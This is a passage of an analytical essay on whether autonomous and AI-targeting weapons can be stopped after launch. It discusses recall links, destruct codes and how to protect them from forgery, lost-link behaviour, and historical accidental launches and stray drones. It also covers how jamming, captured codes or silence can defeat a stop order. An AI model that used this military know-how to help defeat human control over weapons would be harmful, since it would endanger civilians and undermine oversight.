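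According to Meduza, Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told the *New York Times* in July 2026 that Ukrainian forces were also testing AI systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Nobody has reported deaths from attacks by these systems. Fedorov's statement is more informative than an accusation against an enemy would be, because he was describing his own country's forces. But it doesn't include how many such weapons Ukraine has, or whether their crews can still contact them.

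The trials seem to conflict with Ukraine's own rules. UNITED24 Media reports that the defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target in the final stages of an interception. It also reports that Ukraine has no official policy on AI-driven autonomous weapons, so the rules may be narrower than they seem or may exempt tests. Andrew Hoskins, a University of Edinburgh professor quoted in the article, expects a country fighting for its existence to use whatever means it has.

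United States policy is more permissive. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the Pentagon does not require a human in the loop, despite the common belief that it does. If American commanders keep a control link to their weapons, it will be largely because they find it useful.

### Why forces still want a link

Schwencke (2026), in *For the U.S., the autonomous battlefield must have a tether*, argues that autonomous weapons should keep a control link, and describes the preference for keeping a human on the loop as "more than a normative one", meaning that there are military as well as moral reasons for it.

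One reason to keep a control link is that targets change. A tank column may turn back, or a more important target may appear a few kilometres away, and a crew with a link can redirect a drone already in the air. Without a link, the drone keeps looking for whatever its crew described at launch.

Commanders also need to know what a strike achieved. Otherwise they may attack a target they have already destroyed or send soldiers towards a gun that still works. In the Bakhmut test, the drones sent back nothing, so the operators had to fly other drones, with working links, over the same ground. An army that uses weapons without a control link to escape jamming may still need a radio or cable link to find out whether they worked.

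A weapon that attacks everything in an area can also endanger its own side. It is usable only while friendly troops stay out of that area, and front lines move. Soldiers can get lost or advance sooner than planned. With a link, a commander who learns of this after launch can call off the attack. People make terrible mistakes too, as the title of *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) acknowledges. Ramos, whose US Army Ranger platoon fought a 27-hour battle in Afghanistan in 2009, still argues for human judgement.

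An enemy can still disrupt a weapon that has no operator's link. Otenli (2026), in *The vulnerability of autonomous warfare systems*, points out that operations may depend on "a link, a signal, a position fix, or a software service". The Zaporizhzhia drones apparently used stored pictures of the ground instead of satellite positioning, but a drone that navigates by camera can have trouble in fog or darkness, or over ground that no longer matches the pictures.

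Armies also want their machines to work together, which usually means more messages between them. Bondar and Mande are most interested in the software that coordinates the drones. It combines sensor reports, assigns targets and times the attacks of hundreds of machines, as Small Wars Journal's *The drone is not the weapon. The software commanding it is* (2026) explains. Petraeus and Flanagan likewise expect autonomous systems to form units the size of a platoon or even a battalion, which would share information and coordinate without human intervention. Such a unit might have no operator, but its machines would carry receivers, and a stop order could travel through the same network if its designers allowed for one.

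War is pushing armies hard towards weapons that keep working when the control link fails, and a computer costing a few hundred dollars may now be enough for a drone to pick its own target. The push towards weapons that can never receive a message is much weaker. It is strongest for cheap drones on one-way flights against fixed places, such as a petrol station, where the crew don't expect to change their minds and can judge the damage later. For most other missions, an army loses something it wants by leaving out the receiver.

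## Recall and remote destruction: stopping a weapon by message

The argument's first premise, that no message can stop a machine that cannot receive messages, is true by definition. But having a receiver doesn't guarantee that somebody can stop the machine. The operator may not know that anything is wrong, or may find out too late. A falling bomb has no engine to turn it round, even if its radio works perfectly. A receiver's usefulness depends on the chance that a recall would work, which for some weapons is close to zero.

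### Five conditions for a recall

A person who supervises an autonomous machine needs situational awareness (an understanding of what the machine is doing and what is around it), enough time to step in, and a mechanism for doing so, such as a communication link or physical controls. These conditions come from the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross that draws on experience with civilian robots. On a factory robot, the mechanism may be a red button on the wall. For a weapon in flight it has several parts that can fail separately, which makes five conditions in all:

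1. Somebody notices the error.
2. Somebody with the authority to stop the attack has time to decide.
3. A message can reach the weapon.
4. The weapon recognises the message as a genuine order.
5. The weapon can still comply.

A crew that launches a missile by accident usually knows at once that the missile should be stopped, even without a camera picture. It is much harder to notice that a weapon's software has mistaken a bus for an armoured vehicle, because the operator has to see and understand the picture before the weapon strikes. The ICRC warns that supervision can fail even when the operator can see events. People tend to defer to a machine's output, a tendency called automation bias, and they may feel that the machine bears the responsibility.

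The person who notices a mistake often can't give the order to stop the weapon. A soldier near the target may see a drone heading for the wrong house, but has to contact the drone's crew, who may then have to ask a commander.

Weapons differ in how they can comply with a stop order. A drone that has used most of its battery can't return to its crew, but it may be able to crash in an empty field. A ballistic missile whose engines have burned out can't turn back, so the only useful orders are to disarm the warhead or blow it up.

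A recall works only if all five conditions hold. If each held 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a recall would work about 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). In practice, several may fail together. For example, jamming that blocks the stop order can also block the reports that would have alerted the operator.

### How much time is left

Suppose a crew launches a weapon at the wrong target, 60 kilometres away. Somebody notices after two minutes, a commander takes another minute to decide, and sending the order and having the weapon act on it takes another half minute.

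| | Drone at 180 km/h | Missile at 900 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time over 60 km | 20 min | 4 min |
| Left after noticing (2 min) | 18 min | 2 min |
| Left after deciding (1 min) | 17 min | 1 min |
| Left after sending and obeying (30 s) | 16 min 30 s | 30 s |

The drone breaks off almost 50 kilometres from the target, and the missile breaks off 7.5 kilometres from it. If the commander had spent another 30 seconds checking the map, the order would have reached the missile too late. A missile flying at 3,600 kilometres an hour would cover the whole 60 kilometres in one minute, before anybody had noticed the mistake. Even a commander with a legal duty to cancel the attack would still need minutes to notice the mistake and send the order.

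The time available to stop a missile depends on its distance from the target as well as its speed. A missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour takes over an hour to reach a target 1,000 kilometres away, which leaves plenty of time to reconsider the attack.

For a weapon that searches for its target, recall is much better at correcting a bad launch than a bad match, because a bad launch leaves more time to act. If a Harpy's crew had a control link and learned that they had sent it to the wrong area, they might have a couple of hours to call it off. But if the Harpy matched the wrong signal, they would have only the time between the match and the strike.

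### Weapons that accept orders after launch

In 2019 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reported that people supervised almost all existing autonomous weapons in real time and could divert or deactivate them. It cited a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute survey that had found 49 systems that met the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon.

That is less reassuring about drones, because most of those weapons defended a ship, a base or a vehicle, and the vast majority could not move by themselves. An operator beside a gun can stop it from firing without sending a radio signal across a battlefield, but cannot stop shells it has already fired. The survey also predates drones like the ones that struck Zaporizhzhia, which had no antenna to receive an operator's messages.

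Some weapons can take new orders after launch. The current American Tomahawk cruise missile, unlike the anti-ship version of the 1980s, has a two-way satellite link that lets its controllers redirect it to a different target. The Harop, a newer relative of the Harpy, sends images from its camera to an operator, who can call off an attack and have the aircraft resume its search. Both weapons are large and expensive compared with the small drones at the front in Ukraine, so the cost of a radio is easier to justify.

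### The two generals

Even a link that usually works leaves some doubt about whether an order has arrived. Computer scientists call an extreme form of this doubt the two generals problem, or the coordinated attack problem.

Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. If they attack together they will win, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. General A sends a proposal to attack at dawn. A won't attack without knowing that the proposal arrived, so General B sends back a confirmation. B knows that A won't attack without the confirmation but doesn't know whether it arrived, so A has to confirm that too, and so on.

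Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, present a proof that no number of confirmations is enough, even if every messenger gets through. Suppose some plan did guarantee a joint attack. Whoever sends the last message must attack without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals always attack together, the other general must also attack whether or not it arrives. The last message is therefore unnecessary, and the generals can drop it. The same reasoning removes the message before it, and eventually every message. The plan would then have to work without any messages, which is impossible because B would never have heard of it.

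An operator who orders a drone to stop is in a similar position. If no confirmation comes back, the drone may have missed the order, or it may have obeyed and its reply was lost. If the confirmation does arrive, the operator knows that the drone has the order, but the drone has no signal that its reply got through. Each further message confirms the previous one but needs confirmation itself, so the two sides never reach complete agreement that the attack is off.

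This is less of a problem for recall than for the generals, who are stuck because each refuses to act without being sure of the other. Designers can program a drone to break off when it receives the first valid stop order, whether or not the operator ever finds out, so one message that gets through is enough. The operator can also repeat the order. If each transmission has an even chance of getting through and failures are independent, ten transmissions will all fail less than once in a thousand times. Under steady jamming, failures aren't independent, and the tenth attempt will probably fail for the same reason as the first.

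The problem matters more when somebody else has to act on the recall. A commander who wants to send an ambulance into the area has to assume the drone is still there without confirmation that it has left. Replacing one drone with another is harder still. If the first drone is supposed to break off only after the second has taken over its target, a lost message can leave both attacking or neither.

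### Bombers and ballistic missiles

Another way to deal with an unreliable link is to treat silence as an order to turn back. In 1958, the head of the US Air Force described such an arrangement for nuclear bombers, called "Fail Safe", to his fellow service chiefs in *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*. On warning of a Soviet attack, the crews would take off and fly towards their targets, but they would turn back at a set point unless they had received a "go" word. According to Time's Cold War report *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, commanders would almost certainly recall the bombers long before that point if the alarm was false.

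In the air force's tests, the go word reached 95 per cent of the aircraft. Suppose 100 bombers take off because of a false alarm, and five of them can't receive messages. Under the Fail Safe rule, all 100 turn back because nobody sends a go word. If the crews had orders to attack unless recalled, 95 would turn back and five would go on to drop nuclear bombs. In a real war, the Fail Safe rule would mean that five of the 100 bombers missed the go word and turned back, which the air force was willing to accept.

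Most drone crews in Ukraine would not accept a weapon that needs a go message, because an enemy could defeat it just by jamming the message.

*Launch on Warning*, a collection of declassified American documents (Burr, 2001), describes how bombers could orbit near Soviet territory while they waited for orders, whereas nobody could recall an intercontinental missile after launch. Partly for this reason, planners at the National Security Council thought it "questionable" in July 1960 that the United States would fire "irrecallable" missiles solely because a warning system had reported an attack. A radar network then under construction would give at most 15 minutes' notice, and the planners doubted that it would be reliable enough.

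They had good reason to worry about false alarms. Burr recounts that the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was later phoned in the middle of the night and told that 2,200 Soviet missiles were on their way. Somebody had put a tape for a military exercise into a warning computer. Brzezinski learned of the mistake just before calling President Carter, who would have had between three and seven minutes to decide. After a warning like that, a president could launch bombers and recall them an hour later, but could not recall missiles.

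### Destroying a missile by radio

A ballistic missile can't turn back, but a radio signal can destroy it in flight. Test ranges have relied on this for decades. A missile on a test flight carries a receiver and explosive charges, and a safety officer on the ground sends the destruct command if the missile leaves its planned path.

On 1 November 2023, the US military used this system to destroy an unarmed Minuteman III intercontinental missile after something went wrong on a test flight from California. *Minuteman III Test Provides Vital Data Before Termination*, a statement by Space Launch Delta 30, the unit responsible, calls this a safe termination. The War Zone's *Minuteman III Ballistic Missile Ordered To Destroy Itself During Test Launch* explains that "termination" is a euphemism for a self-destruct command.

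Even on a test range, where people are watching for trouble, an officer may have only 2.5 seconds to read the data and decide, because the command takes time to send. Mobility Engineering's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable*, which gives this figure, also reports that American federal launch sites were to require automatic on-board termination units from 2025.

The United States had no system for remotely destroying its operational nuclear missiles after launch when the physicist Frankel (1990) proposed one in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union had each promised to make every effort to disarm or destroy its own nuclear weapon after an accident or an unauthorised launch. Frankel could find no official study of how the United States would do this.

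In Frankel's scheme, satellites that watched for the heat of Soviet launches would also detect American ones, and sensors at the missile fields would confirm them. A control centre would receive this information. Only people with the authority to order a launch could decide that one was unauthorised and order the missile's destruction. The centre would then send a code by satellite to receivers on the re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry the warheads. He calculated that a satellite in geostationary orbit would need a transmitter of no more than 12 watts, about as much as a bright LED bulb uses.

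The cheapest method would have been to disarm the warhead by radio and let it fall. Frankel thought this wasn't enough, because the country in its path would still see a missile coming and might retaliate without proof that it was harmless. An ordinary explosion might not convince that country, since a dishonest government could stage one and leave the warhead intact. So Frankel also considered setting off the warhead itself at very low power, far out in space, where other countries' satellites could detect the X-rays.

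Cruise missiles would have been easier to deal with, since they have wings and steering and can take hours to arrive. A message could disarm the warhead, turn the missile towards empty ocean and make it climb high enough for radar to track it.

The scheme might have made leaders readier to launch their missiles, if they believed they could destroy them in flight. Frankel calculated that a destruct system would give a president about 20 extra minutes to find out whether a reported attack was real, and recognized that this would make launching on a warning more credible. He acknowledged the argument that a president might use it to "play chicken", but thought the history of the previous 40 years made this unlikely. The history of the bombers gives the worry some support. In March 1958 the air force chief felt able to order that they take off automatically in an emergency, because they could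 turn back. Commanders might likewise be readier to launch drones if they count on being able to recall them.

### Could an enemy send the signal?

The military resisted command destruct largely because it feared an enemy would use it. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* quotes General Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, objecting that any recall or self-destruct mechanism would let people with inside knowledge turn the weapons into duds. It also quotes the journalist Eric Schlosser, who writes that the command kept destruct mechanisms off its operational missiles because the Soviets might find a way to trigger them all in flight. One stolen secret could then disable all the missiles a country relied on to deter an attack. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the services were still resisting in February 1990,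 when Senator Sam Nunn urged the Pentagon to overrule them.

Frankel replied that a destruct code could work like the combination of a bank vault, with a random string of 32 ones and zeros stored in the missile and at the control centre. There are about 4.3 billion such strings, so if the receiver accepted only 100 attempts, an enemy would have about one chance in 43 million of guessing the code. Because each code was random, an enemy who intercepted one would learn nothing about the next.

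Theft was a more serious danger than guessing. Frankel suggested changing the codes regularly, storing them in separate places and splitting each one between two or more centres, so that no single spy could steal a complete code. He accepted that some risk would remain. His final safeguard was another code that would permanently switch off the destruct receiver. Leaders could send it once they had irrevocably decided to go to war, which would make any stolen destruct codes useless.

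That answers the generals' objection, but using the disabling code would also end the leaders' own ability to stop the missiles. Frankel's system could have stopped an accidental or unauthorised launch, but it could not have helped a government that used the code and then regretted its decision.

Experience on test ranges suggests that an unprotected destruct signal is a weakness even without an enemy. The standard American system used a sequence of three radio tones. Tow and Arce (2008), in *Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS) Flight Demonstration and Results*, list two inadvertent terminations among the reasons for replacing it: a Global Hawk reconnaissance drone in 1999 and a Strategic Target System rocket in 2001. The new system encrypts its commands. Each command identifies the range, the transmitter and the intended vehicle, and carries a running count that helps the receiver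 reject forgeries. In October 2007, engineers in Florida used the new system to destroy an AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile, in flight.

This kind of protection need not cost a drone manufacturer much, since a computer that can recognise a propane tank in a camera picture can easily check a code. Capture is the bigger problem for cheap weapons. If the Zaporizhzhia drones had all had a receiver and shared one secret stop code, Ukrainian experts could have read the code from the unencrypted computer they recovered, and Ukraine could have used it to stop the rest.

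Digital signatures prevent an enemy from using a captured drone to forge a stop order. A commander signs the order with a secret key that stays at headquarters, and each drone carries only a public key, which can check a signature but can't create one. A spy could still steal the secret key, and an enemy could still jam the message. But the risk of forgery is a much weaker reason for leaving out a receiver than it was when the generals first raised it.

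### Three accidental launches

Accidental launches in peacetime should be the easiest cases for recall, because there is no jamming and nobody has to judge whether a target is lawful before stopping the missile. But the missiles launched by accident in Taiwan in 2016 and India in 2022 carried no receiver for a stop order, and the one launched over Estonia in 2018 disappeared.

On 1 July 2016, a Taiwanese petty officer, Kao Chia-chun, was on a corvette in port, preparing for an exercise that was only supposed to simulate a missile launch. Chen's *MND explains cause of missile incident* reports the official findings that Kao had connected all four of the ship's missiles to the firing system instead of two, and that he pressed the launch button by accident after his supervisor left him alone in the operations room. The supervisor had also set the system to combat mode for two of the missiles,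 according to the Central News Agency (2016).

DW's *Taiwan admits accidental missile launch* (2016) reports that a Hsiung Feng III supersonic anti-ship missile flew about 75 kilometres and hit a fishing boat. It killed the captain, Huang Wen-chung, and injured three of his crew. The warhead was live but did not explode, which the defence ministry put down to the boat's light structure.

The missile came down a little more than two minutes after launch, according to the Central News Agency's *Accidental firing of missile likely due to human error* (2016). At the pace assumed for the 60-kilometre example, somebody would only just have noticed. An officer with a destruct button might have been quicker, since there was nothing to debate, but the crew had no such button. Taiwan News' *Mistakenly-fired missile unable to be destroyed externally* (2016) reports that the armed forces put remotely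 operated self-destruct mechanisms on most of the missiles they use in exercises and tests. The missile fired by mistake had none because the crew were not taking part in a formal exercise, the ministry explained, according to Taipei Times' *Ministry seeks to debunk missile launch conspiracies* (2016).

On 7 August 2018, a Spanish Eurofighter on a NATO exercise over Estonia fired a live AMRAAM. Molenda (2018), in *Spanish Eurofighter Performs Unauthorized Missile Launch During NATO Exercise*, explains that the pilot must normally take several steps before the aircraft releases a weapon, but a "visual mode" for sudden close combat skips some of them. Investigators were looking into whether the pilot had switched this mode on by mistake. The Estonian Ministry of Defence's *Estonia concludes its investigation of AMRAAM air-to-air missile incident last year* (2019) attributes the launch to the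 pilot's failure to follow safety rules.

The missile, which carried up to 10 kilograms of explosives, should have destroyed itself automatically in such an accident, according to DW, but it may have reached the ground instead. Searchers still hadn't found it when the investigation ended six months later, so it is unclear whether the mechanism worked. The Florida test shows that engineers can equip an AMRAAM to destroy itself on command, but the receiver they used was part of a special instrument package. The Estonian ministry did not report any attempt to send a command to the missile over Estonia. It said airliners were safe because NATO members had cleared civil aircraft from the training area beforehand.

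India's accident lasted longer than Taiwan's and could have had far worse consequences. On 9 March 2022, its air force accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan, which also has nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022) says it was very probably a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile. Pakistani radar tracked it for 6 minutes and 46 seconds, until it crashed near Mian Channu, damaging property but hurting nobody. The likely launch site was about 175 kilometres from where the radar first detected the missile, which would add three or four minutes to the flight at the missile's speed.

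Ten minutes would probably have been enough time to send a destruct command. But the BrahMos does not appear to have a self-destruct mechanism, so the crew had no way to abort.

The Indian government first attributed the launch to "a technical malfunction" (Arms Control Association, *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*, 2022). An air force inquiry later blamed three officers for departing from standard procedures, and they lost their posts (Kadidal, 2022). In 2024 the air force told a court that the missile's combat connectors had remained attached to a junction box (Editorji, *IAF reveals what led to accidental BrahMos missile firing towards Pakistan*, 2024). Kazmi, writing for a Pakistani institute, cites an Indian officer, Wing Commander Sharma, who claimed that there was a bright red warning about the danger of firing a live weapon. The air force rejected Sharma's charges.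 In India, as in Taiwan, unplugging the missile would have been a more reliable safeguard than any radio signal.

Pakistan might have tried to shoot the missile down, but its officials said that their forces follow different procedures in peacetime. India could also have warned Pakistan through the military hotlines the two countries keep for emergencies, but Pakistani officials say it did not use them. Frankel had insisted that any system for destroying stray missiles must include an immediate message to the country in their path. Pakistan reportedly suspended all flights for nearly six hours and put frontline bases on high alert. A phone call could not have stopped the missile, but Pakistan would have known that the launch was an accident before anyone there had to decide whether it was an attack.

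## Limits set before launch and behaviour when contact is lost

The argument's third premise is that limits people set before launch do not replace recall. Unlike a recall, a limit needs no message, so an enemy can't block it by jamming. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that the prospect of jamming makes restrictions on the weapon itself more important, because jamming may prevent supervision during the attack. The premise holds only if these restrictions fail to prevent errors that a recall would have corrected.

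### How a weapon can stop without a message

Designers and crews can limit how long a weapon works, where it goes, how often it attacks and what it attacks. They can also arrange for an unexploded weapon to destroy itself or become harmless.

| Limit | Errors it contains | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Timer | A search that continues after the situation has changed | Anything the weapon hits before the time is up |
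| Fuel or battery | The same, even if the software has failed | The same, and the warhead may still be live after a crash |
| Geographic boundary | A weapon that wanders off towards a town | Harm to civilians or friendly troops inside the boundary |
| Cap on the number of attacks | One faulty machine that attacks again and again | The first wrong attack |
| Narrow target type | Attacks on objects that look nothing like the target | Attacks on lookalikes, or on real targets that are no longer lawful |
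| Self-destruction | A live weapon left for somebody to find | Harm before the weapon destroys itself, or to people nearby when it does |
| Self-deactivation | A weapon that waits years for a victim | Harm before the battery dies, or from the explosive that remains |

A small drone that flies at 60 kilometres an hour and has a half-hour battery could end up anywhere within 30 kilometres of its crew, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. A 15-minute timer halves the distance, which cuts the area to about 700 square kilometres. A circular boundary with a radius of two kilometres cuts it to less than 13 square kilometres.

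A geographic boundary limits a drone much more tightly than a timer does, but it depends on the drone's navigation, whereas a timer needs only a clock. If false satellite signals shift the drone's calculated position by five kilometres, it will stay inside a circle five kilometres from the intended one. A boundary also doesn't protect the people inside it. The Russian crew whose drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia had apparently sent it to a single petrol station, which is about as small an area as a boundary could cover.

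A target type can be narrow or broad. Boulanin and colleagues explain that designers can define it by heat, weight, speed, electromagnetic signals or appearance. They add that tanks raise fewer concerns than vehicles civilians also drive. Users can add a list of places the weapon must not strike, such as schools and hospitals, but the list protects only the places somebody has mapped. The law also protects people and objects according to what they are doing, which can change in a moment. A soldier who surrenders may look the same to a sensor as one still fighting.

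A cap on attacks per drone can restrain a reusable drone with several missiles, but a thousand single-use drones can still make a thousand attacks. A coordinated swarm could stop after its first ten hits because its members can keep a shared count. Independent drones can't keep one, so they might all attack the same truck even after it has already been hit.

Boulanin and colleagues also describe fail-safe mechanisms, which stop a weapon, destroy it or send it back when it leaves its set area, exceeds its set time or malfunctions. These mechanisms work best with their own clock and power supply. If the software that picks targets also enforces the boundary, one bug can disable both functions. Battery life is the most dependable limit on a small drone, because a flat battery ends the flight whatever the software does.

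All these limits deal with errors that somebody thought of before launch. They don't cover a ceasefire that begins after launch, or a bus full of evacuees that breaks down beside the target, but a person with a working link could respond to such events.

How much this matters depends largely on how long the weapon keeps going. In the earlier example of a weapon launched at the wrong target, noticing the mistake, deciding to recall the weapon and carrying out the order took three and a half minutes. If the weapon had stopped by itself after three minutes, a recall would have come too late to help. A HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, which would leave one minute in which a recall could help. A Harpy would leave about two and a half hours.

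The type of target also matters. Boulanin and colleagues think that some weapons that attack objects could operate without supervision in narrow circumstances, if they had tight limits and no civilians were at risk. They think weapons that attack people would probably always need supervision or direct remote control. The third premise is therefore strongest for a weapon that searches for people for hours, and weakest for one that spends a few minutes searching for tanks in a valley without civilians.

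### Two ways to treat silence

If a weapon has a control link, its designers have to decide what it should do when it receives no signal. It can either continue unless told to stop, or stop unless told to continue. The American nuclear bombers of 1958 would have done the second at their turn-back point. A dead man's handle on a train also works this way, because the brakes come on when the driver lets go.

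If the operator's radio breaks, the enemy jams the link or a shell kills the operator, the attack continues under the first design and ends under the second. The second design's drawback is that ordinary radio trouble can end an attack that the attacking side still wants.

Suppose a drone is sent a permission message every ten seconds, and a fifth of the messages are lost at random. If the drone stopped at the first missing message, it would fly for less than a minute on average, so its designers would let it miss a few. The chance of losing any given three messages in a row is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent, and for five in a row it is 0.032 per cent.

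Those chances look tiny, but a 20-minute flight involves 120 messages, so there are many opportunities for a bad run.

| Missed messages before the drone stops | Chance that one particular run is all lost | Chance of a false stop in 20 minutes | Longest the drone continues after its last permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8% | about 54% | 30 seconds |
| 5 | 0.032% | about 3% | 50 seconds |

With a limit of three, more than half of all flights would end for no good reason. A limit of five nearly solves that problem, but an attack that the operator wants to end may go on for another 20 seconds, during which a drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers an extra kilometre. The operator can also send a stop order, and the silence that follows is then a backup if the order gets lost.

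In practice, lost messages come in clusters. A drone that spends a minute behind a hill will miss six messages in a row, whatever the average loss rate is. Designers would have to plan for the longest gap they expect, but each extra message they allow the drone to miss lengthens an unwanted attack by ten seconds.

Sustained jamming would outlast any reasonable allowance for lost contact. Every drone in the jammed area would then stop, however many there were, so the enemy could stop them without forging a stop order. An army at war would seldom choose this design, for the same reason that it would reject a weapon that needs a go message. Ten thousand drones built this way could be easier to stop than a single AI, but they would not be independent machines, because they would need messages to keep going.

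One compromise is a permission that lasts ten minutes, which is long enough to cross a strip of jammed ground, though an unwanted attack could also last that long. A permission that lasts as long as the battery has practically the same effect as requiring none. Another compromise is to require a final permission at the edge of friendly territory, where the link still works, and rely on a timer and a boundary after that.

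Boulanin and colleagues suggest that a weapon may need less supervision on the way to its target area than when it is armed and searching. But the communication link is likely to be best on the way out and worst near the enemy's jammers. An operator asked for final permission can catch a mistaken launch, but can't correct the weapon if it misidentifies a target half an hour later.

### Return, circle, land or carry on

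A train can brake when messages stop arriving, but an aircraft cannot simply stop, so its designers or crew program what it will do instead. This is called its lost-link behaviour, and the usual choices are to return, circle, land or carry on.

Returning home after losing contact suits an expensive drone. A one-way attack drone may not have enough battery to get back, and its crew may not want a live warhead coming towards them. Circling gives the link time to recover but uses up fuel. Landing ends the flight quickly, but the drone may come down on a busy road or in front of enemy soldiers. Designers can combine these options, so that a drone circles for five minutes, then heads home, and lands if its battery runs low. Carrying on is the only option that leaves the attack in progress, and it is the natural choice for a weapon that has to work despite jamming.

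On 16 August 1956, the US Navy launched a Hellcat in California, a propeller-driven fighter from the Second World War converted into an unarmed, radio-controlled target. The aircraft stopped responding to commands over the Pacific and turned towards Los Angeles. The transmitter on the ground or the receiver in the aircraft may have failed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Battle of Palmdale'*.

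The navy called for help, and two air force jets caught up with the Hellcat. *The Battle of Palmdale*, an account by the X-Hunters, two enthusiasts who traced the wreck, reports that the crews waited to fire until it was clear of populated areas. A design fault then prevented their automatic system from firing in a turn. The jets no longer had gun sights, because nobody had expected the pilots to aim unguided rockets by hand. The crews fired all 208 of their rockets, and all of them missed.

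The rockets started fires that burned about 600 acres of brush, and 500 firefighters needed two days to control them. Fragments went through two homes in Palmdale and damaged a car, but nobody was hurt. The Hellcat eventually ran out of fuel and crashed in the desert, cutting three power lines. Nearly all the damage came from the attempt to stop it sooner, but that was partly luck, since the aircraft had already flown over Los Angeles and could have run out of fuel there.

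On 13 September 2009, operators lost control of a Reaper, a large armed drone, on a combat mission over Afghanistan. It was on course to leave the country when a crewed aircraft brought it down in a remote area, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9*, which draws on leaked Pentagon documents, adds that the Reaper was heading for Tajikistan and that repeated attempts to regain control had failed. An F-15E fighter fired a missile that knocked out the drone's engine. At the last minute, the controller regained the link and steered the Reaper into a mountainside.

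One guided missile succeeded where 208 unguided rockets had failed, but the air force had only one slow aircraft to stop and knew where it was. In other cases it did not know the aircraft's location. In May 2009, a Predator, an older and smaller drone, lost contact and failed to return to its base in the war zone, and searchers never found a crash site (U.S. Air Force, *Air Force officials release Predator accident report*, 2009). Another Predator disappeared in September 2017, about 16 hours into its mission. The crew could not re-establish the satellite link, and investigators did not know why (Aviation Today, *Lost Satellite Link Caused 2017 MQ-1B Mishap, Air Force Accident Report Finds*, 2019).

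A third Predator was carrying a Hellfire missile when it lost contact in April 2009. It did not return either, and the U.S. Air Force (2009) reported that the wreckage was found the next day, downwind of its last known position. A return-home program works only if the drone can still fly and navigate, and the fault that cuts the link may also disable the aircraft.

### Strays over the Baltic

A long-range drone that follows preset coordinates does not need a control link, so losing track of its position is a more serious problem than losing contact. In 2026, Ukrainian drones heading for targets in north-western Russia repeatedly strayed into Finland and the Baltic states.

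Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, counted 39 Ukrainian drones that had entered Estonian airspace, according to Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026). Six fell on Estonian territory, including one that hit a power station chimney and one that a Romanian military aircraft shot down. Herem thought the causes might include mistakes in setting the routes, technical errors, and Russian jamming or gunfire.

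Ukraine had sent thousands of drones against targets near Estonia in that period. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, fewer than one in 50 is known to have strayed into Estonia. The true share may be higher, because its radars detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently.

On 18 October, a drone crossed several districts of Lithuania before it crashed and damaged a moving car, whose occupant was unharmed. Ukraine said Russian electronic warfare may have diverted it (Daily Baltic, *Ukraine apologises after drone crashes in Lithuania*, 2026). At least four drones strayed into the Baltic states on one night in November (Sytas and Golubkova, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*, 2026). One alert covered Kaunas, a city of about 300,000 people. NATO jets tried twice that night to shoot down a drone over Lithuania and failed (Euronews,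 *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone*, 2026).

A program that ended the flight at the Russian border might have prevented some of these incidents. But if electronic warfare corrupted a drone's position data, the program might have located it over Russia while it was flying across Lithuania. A timer would still have worked, but if it allowed enough time to reach a distant target, the drone could also fly a long way in the wrong direction before the timer ended the flight.

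A drone that strays off course can also look like an attack. When about 20 Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, Polish leaders called the incursion deliberate, while Russia said it had not planned to hit anything there.

### What the law requires of mines

Mines have the longest record of any weapon that has to stop without receiving a message. In 1907, governments at The Hague agreed on a convention on naval mines that explode on contact with a ship. The text, published by the U.S. State Department, bans drifting mines unless they become harmless within an hour of leaving their users' control. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose.

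Because nobody can call a drifting mine back, the rule limits how long it stays dangerous. A legal study, *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, finds that the convention has not strictly applied in any war since 1907. The convention also does not cover modern influence mines, which react to a ship's sound, magnetism or pressure without touching it. The study nevertheless concludes that the convention helped to shape customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states through their practice.

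The rules for land mines are more detailed. *Amended Protocol II* (1996), part of the convention under which governments now discuss autonomous weapons, covers anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter. It requires each mine to have a mechanism that destroys it and a backup that disables it by permanently using up an essential part, such as a battery.

The protocol also requires designers to ensure that no more than 10 per cent of activated mines fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. With the backup, no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

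If an army scatters 10,000 of these mines, the protocol allows up to 1,000 to remain after 30 days and up to ten to still work after 120 days. If 1,000 fail to destroy themselves, the backup has to disable at least 990 of them. The disabled mines still contain explosive.

The requirements are looser for scattered mines that target vehicles. These need self-destruction or a similar mechanism, plus a backup, only "to the extent feasible", and the protocol sets no limit on their failure rate. Anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand need neither mechanism if the army fences, marks and monitors the minefield to keep civilians out, and clears it before leaving. Most countries have since banned all anti-personnel mines under a separate 1997 treaty.

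### Promised and observed failure rates

American scatterable mines show how self-destruction works in practice. Each mine starts a timer at launch and tests its circuits after it lands. About one in 200 fails the test and explodes immediately. The rest destroy themselves when between 80 and 100 per cent of the set time has passed, so a four-hour mine may explode after three hours and 12 minutes. If a mine fails to self-destruct, its battery should be dead within 90 to 120 days.

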